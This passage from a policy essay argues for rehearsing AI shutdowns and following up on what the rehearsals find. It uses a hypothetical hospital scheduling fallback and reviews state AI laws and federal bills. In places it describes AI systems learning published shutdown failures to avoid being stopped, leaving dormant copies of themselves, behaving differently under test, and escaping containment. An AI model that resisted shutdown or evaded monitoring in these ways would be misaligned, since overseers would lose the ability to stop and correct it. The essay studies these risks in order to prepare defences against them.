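| Finish the work | Nightly records and 24 trained schedulers | Cygnus: the guidance for hospitals remained a draft |
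| Retest | Failed in October, passed in November | None of these findings got this far |

If the network had followed up as British officials did after Cygnus, by autumn it might have had a long draft guide to manual scheduling and marked the finding as complete, but it would still have lost two shifts in a halt.

Even the better process would not have finished before an early emergency. Covid-19 arrived less than five months after Crimson Contagion, and a halt in early August would have come while the hospitals were still in their pause. But they would already have had the staff records, which would have cut the delay from 36 hours to about 16 and left only one shift without a schedule. That is a good reason to start with the fix that saves the most time instead of waiting to make all the fixes at once.

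### Where the comparison with storms and pandemics weakens

A finding about AI can go out of date much faster than one about levees or hospital beds. Within months, the hospitals' vendor might switch to a different model or change the file format the schedulers have learned to use. The shortage of people who can build a schedule by hand would last longer. Each finding could therefore have an expiry date, with a new test whenever the vendor makes a major change.

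Private companies would have to close many of the gaps themselves, and could lose money by doing so. No government profited from the shortage of buses in New Orleans, whereas the invented vendor benefited from its customer's dependence. An AI developer could have more to lose, because it would have to pay for a reliable way of stopping its models, give up sales during a live test and perhaps explain a bad result to its customers. A large hospital network can demand a fallback when it renews a contract, but a small clinic probably can't. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, which were lobbying for binding rules, complained in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments on transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Despite the groups' interest in the outcome, the incentive they describe is clear.

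Secrecy is also easier to justify here than it was for Cygnus. An attacker would like to know which data centres failed to carry out a stop order and how long their operators took to notice. Companies also train models on published text, so an AI system might learn these details and use them to avoid a shutdown. These are reasons to restrict the technical findings, but not to hide the owner's name, the deadline or, in most cases, the result of the retest. The letter also accused AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If that is true, they are unlikely to disclose rehearsal failures voluntarily.

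British officials could estimate the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic from past ones, but there is no similar record of AI halts to estimate from. The hospitals can still work out how likely an interruption would have to be to justify the cost of a fallback. Suppose the fallback saves $2 million each time they lose the AI service. Its $83,200 cost would be justified in the first year if the chance of losing the service that year were at least 4.2% (83,200 ÷ 2,000,000), or about once in 24 years. The fallback also works in an ordinary outage or after a cyberattack, and the hospitals' computer staff should know how often those happen. A fix that is useful only in a deliberate halt, such as a secure way to check that a stop order is genuine, is harder to justify this way.

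An AI halt differs from a hurricane or a pandemic mainly because somebody has to order it. Katrina would have struck whether or not the buses were ready. A governor who knows that six hospitals would lose two shifts in a halt has a reason to hesitate, so an unresolved finding could delay a halt that was needed. If leaders are more willing to order a halt whose damage they can manage, as Gruetzemacher argues, then a fallback for the hospitals would also make a needed halt easier to order, though it could make officials too willing to order one.

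Officials can at least give hospitals a few hours' warning or stop other services first, if the emergency allows it. But they can't assume the halt will be short. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must eliminate the threat before restarting anything, or they would recreate the conditions in which it arose. He warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. A 48-hour schedule may therefore be too easy a test, and the network should also test whether its staff could schedule by hand for weeks.

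### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, but none of these laws requires anyone to hold an exercise or to fix the problems an exercise finds. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

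| Law | Duty to hold an exercise | Duty to fix its findings | Closest thing to follow-up | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Developers must follow their own published safety frameworks | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | The same, and a regulator that can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
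| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | None | None | The same, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would not cover the hospital network, or its vendor unless the vendor also trained such models. A rule for hospitals would more naturally come from health regulators.

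Each large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company wrote in its framework that it would rehearse a shutdown twice a year and retest every failure, it would have to do so or risk a fine. But the company decides what to promise, and the risk of a fine gives its lawyers a good reason to promise little. The company can also change the framework later if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

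The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours. One with a hundred times that revenue takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes.

Developers would not have to report a failed rehearsal as an incident. The laws define a "critical safety incident" as certain kinds of actual harm, or deception by a model that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and a rehearsal in which staff take nine hours to stop a model involves neither. However, all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. After such a rehearsal, the company would find it hard to defend a public claim that it could stop its models in minutes, which unfortunately also gives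 it a reason not to hold the rehearsal.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Still, developers in California and Illinois must send incident reports to their state's emergency management agency, which could invite the developers to joint exercises. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and customers could treat each report as a reminder to repeat their own tests. What California does with its law may influence other governments, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

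New York has a more direct option because the RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting or publication requirements, including on "plans and protocols". Without a new law, the office could ask developers when they last rehearsed a shutdown, what failed and what remains unfixed. Its power to require reports is clearer than any power it may have to require fixes. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits that appeared in earlier drafts of the act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

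Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement did not stop the state's House from passing the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Auditors will examine a developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and authority to carry out the framework. This is close to checking that someone is responsible for acting on findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

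Developers in Illinois do not have to accept the auditors' recommendations. But if auditors found a company breaking its own framework two years in a row, the state's attorney general could seek up to $3 million for the later violation. If a company had promised to hold rehearsals, the annual audit would be somewhat like a retest, but a weak one, because auditors check compliance with the law and are not required to watch anyone stop a model.

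Three bills in Congress would go further than the states, although none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This matters for follow-up because a federal law could otherwise cancel Illinois's first audits, which are still more than a year away. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

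The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That authority could settle who may order some kinds of halt. But HHS was the lead department for pandemics and still could not order other departments to help. Whoever gets the new authority will need to practise using it. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, is still asking for comments on the text, so anyone who wants the law to require a yearly rehearsal, with published fixes and a retest, can propose it now.

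Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could ask for the results of a company's last shutdown rehearsal, if it has held one.

### Small samples, false confidence and prevention

Four exercises (Hurricane Pam, Exercise Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and Event 201) are too few to show how often findings go unfixed or which of these safeguards matters most. Even without more evidence, it's clear that someone with no authority over a contract can't change it. The lack of evidence matters more for the expensive safeguards. Naming an owner costs almost nothing, but holding back a quarter of the budget means running a smaller exercise, and a quarter is only a guess at the right amount.

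Exercises can also make people feel safer than they are. Matt Hancock was reassured to hear that a board was dealing with Cygnus, and a minister who hears that a halt rehearsal went well may stop asking questions too. The danger is greater with AI because the system may not cooperate in a real emergency. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Stopping a cooperative model in ten minutes doesn't show that staff could stop one that resists. Organisers should state this limit when they publish the result. They should also set targets hard enough that some participants fail, because a test that everyone passes the first time was probably too easy.

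Another objection is that the money would do more good if spent on preventing AI systems from escaping control. Gruetzemacher replies that resilience is politically easier than pausing AI development or solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He may be right about the politics, but being easier to achieve politically does not make resilience a better use of the money.

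Whether shutdown preparations compete with alignment work depends on what the money or staff would otherwise be doing. An engineer who spends a month building shutdown tools at an AI company can't spend that month on alignment, so the company has to choose between them. The hospitals' $83,200 would never have gone to alignment research. National programmes to protect food, medicine and power supplies during a shutdown, which Gruetzemacher also recommends, could cost enough to compete with prevention, so their supporters should have to show that the programmes would reduce the danger more than prevention would.
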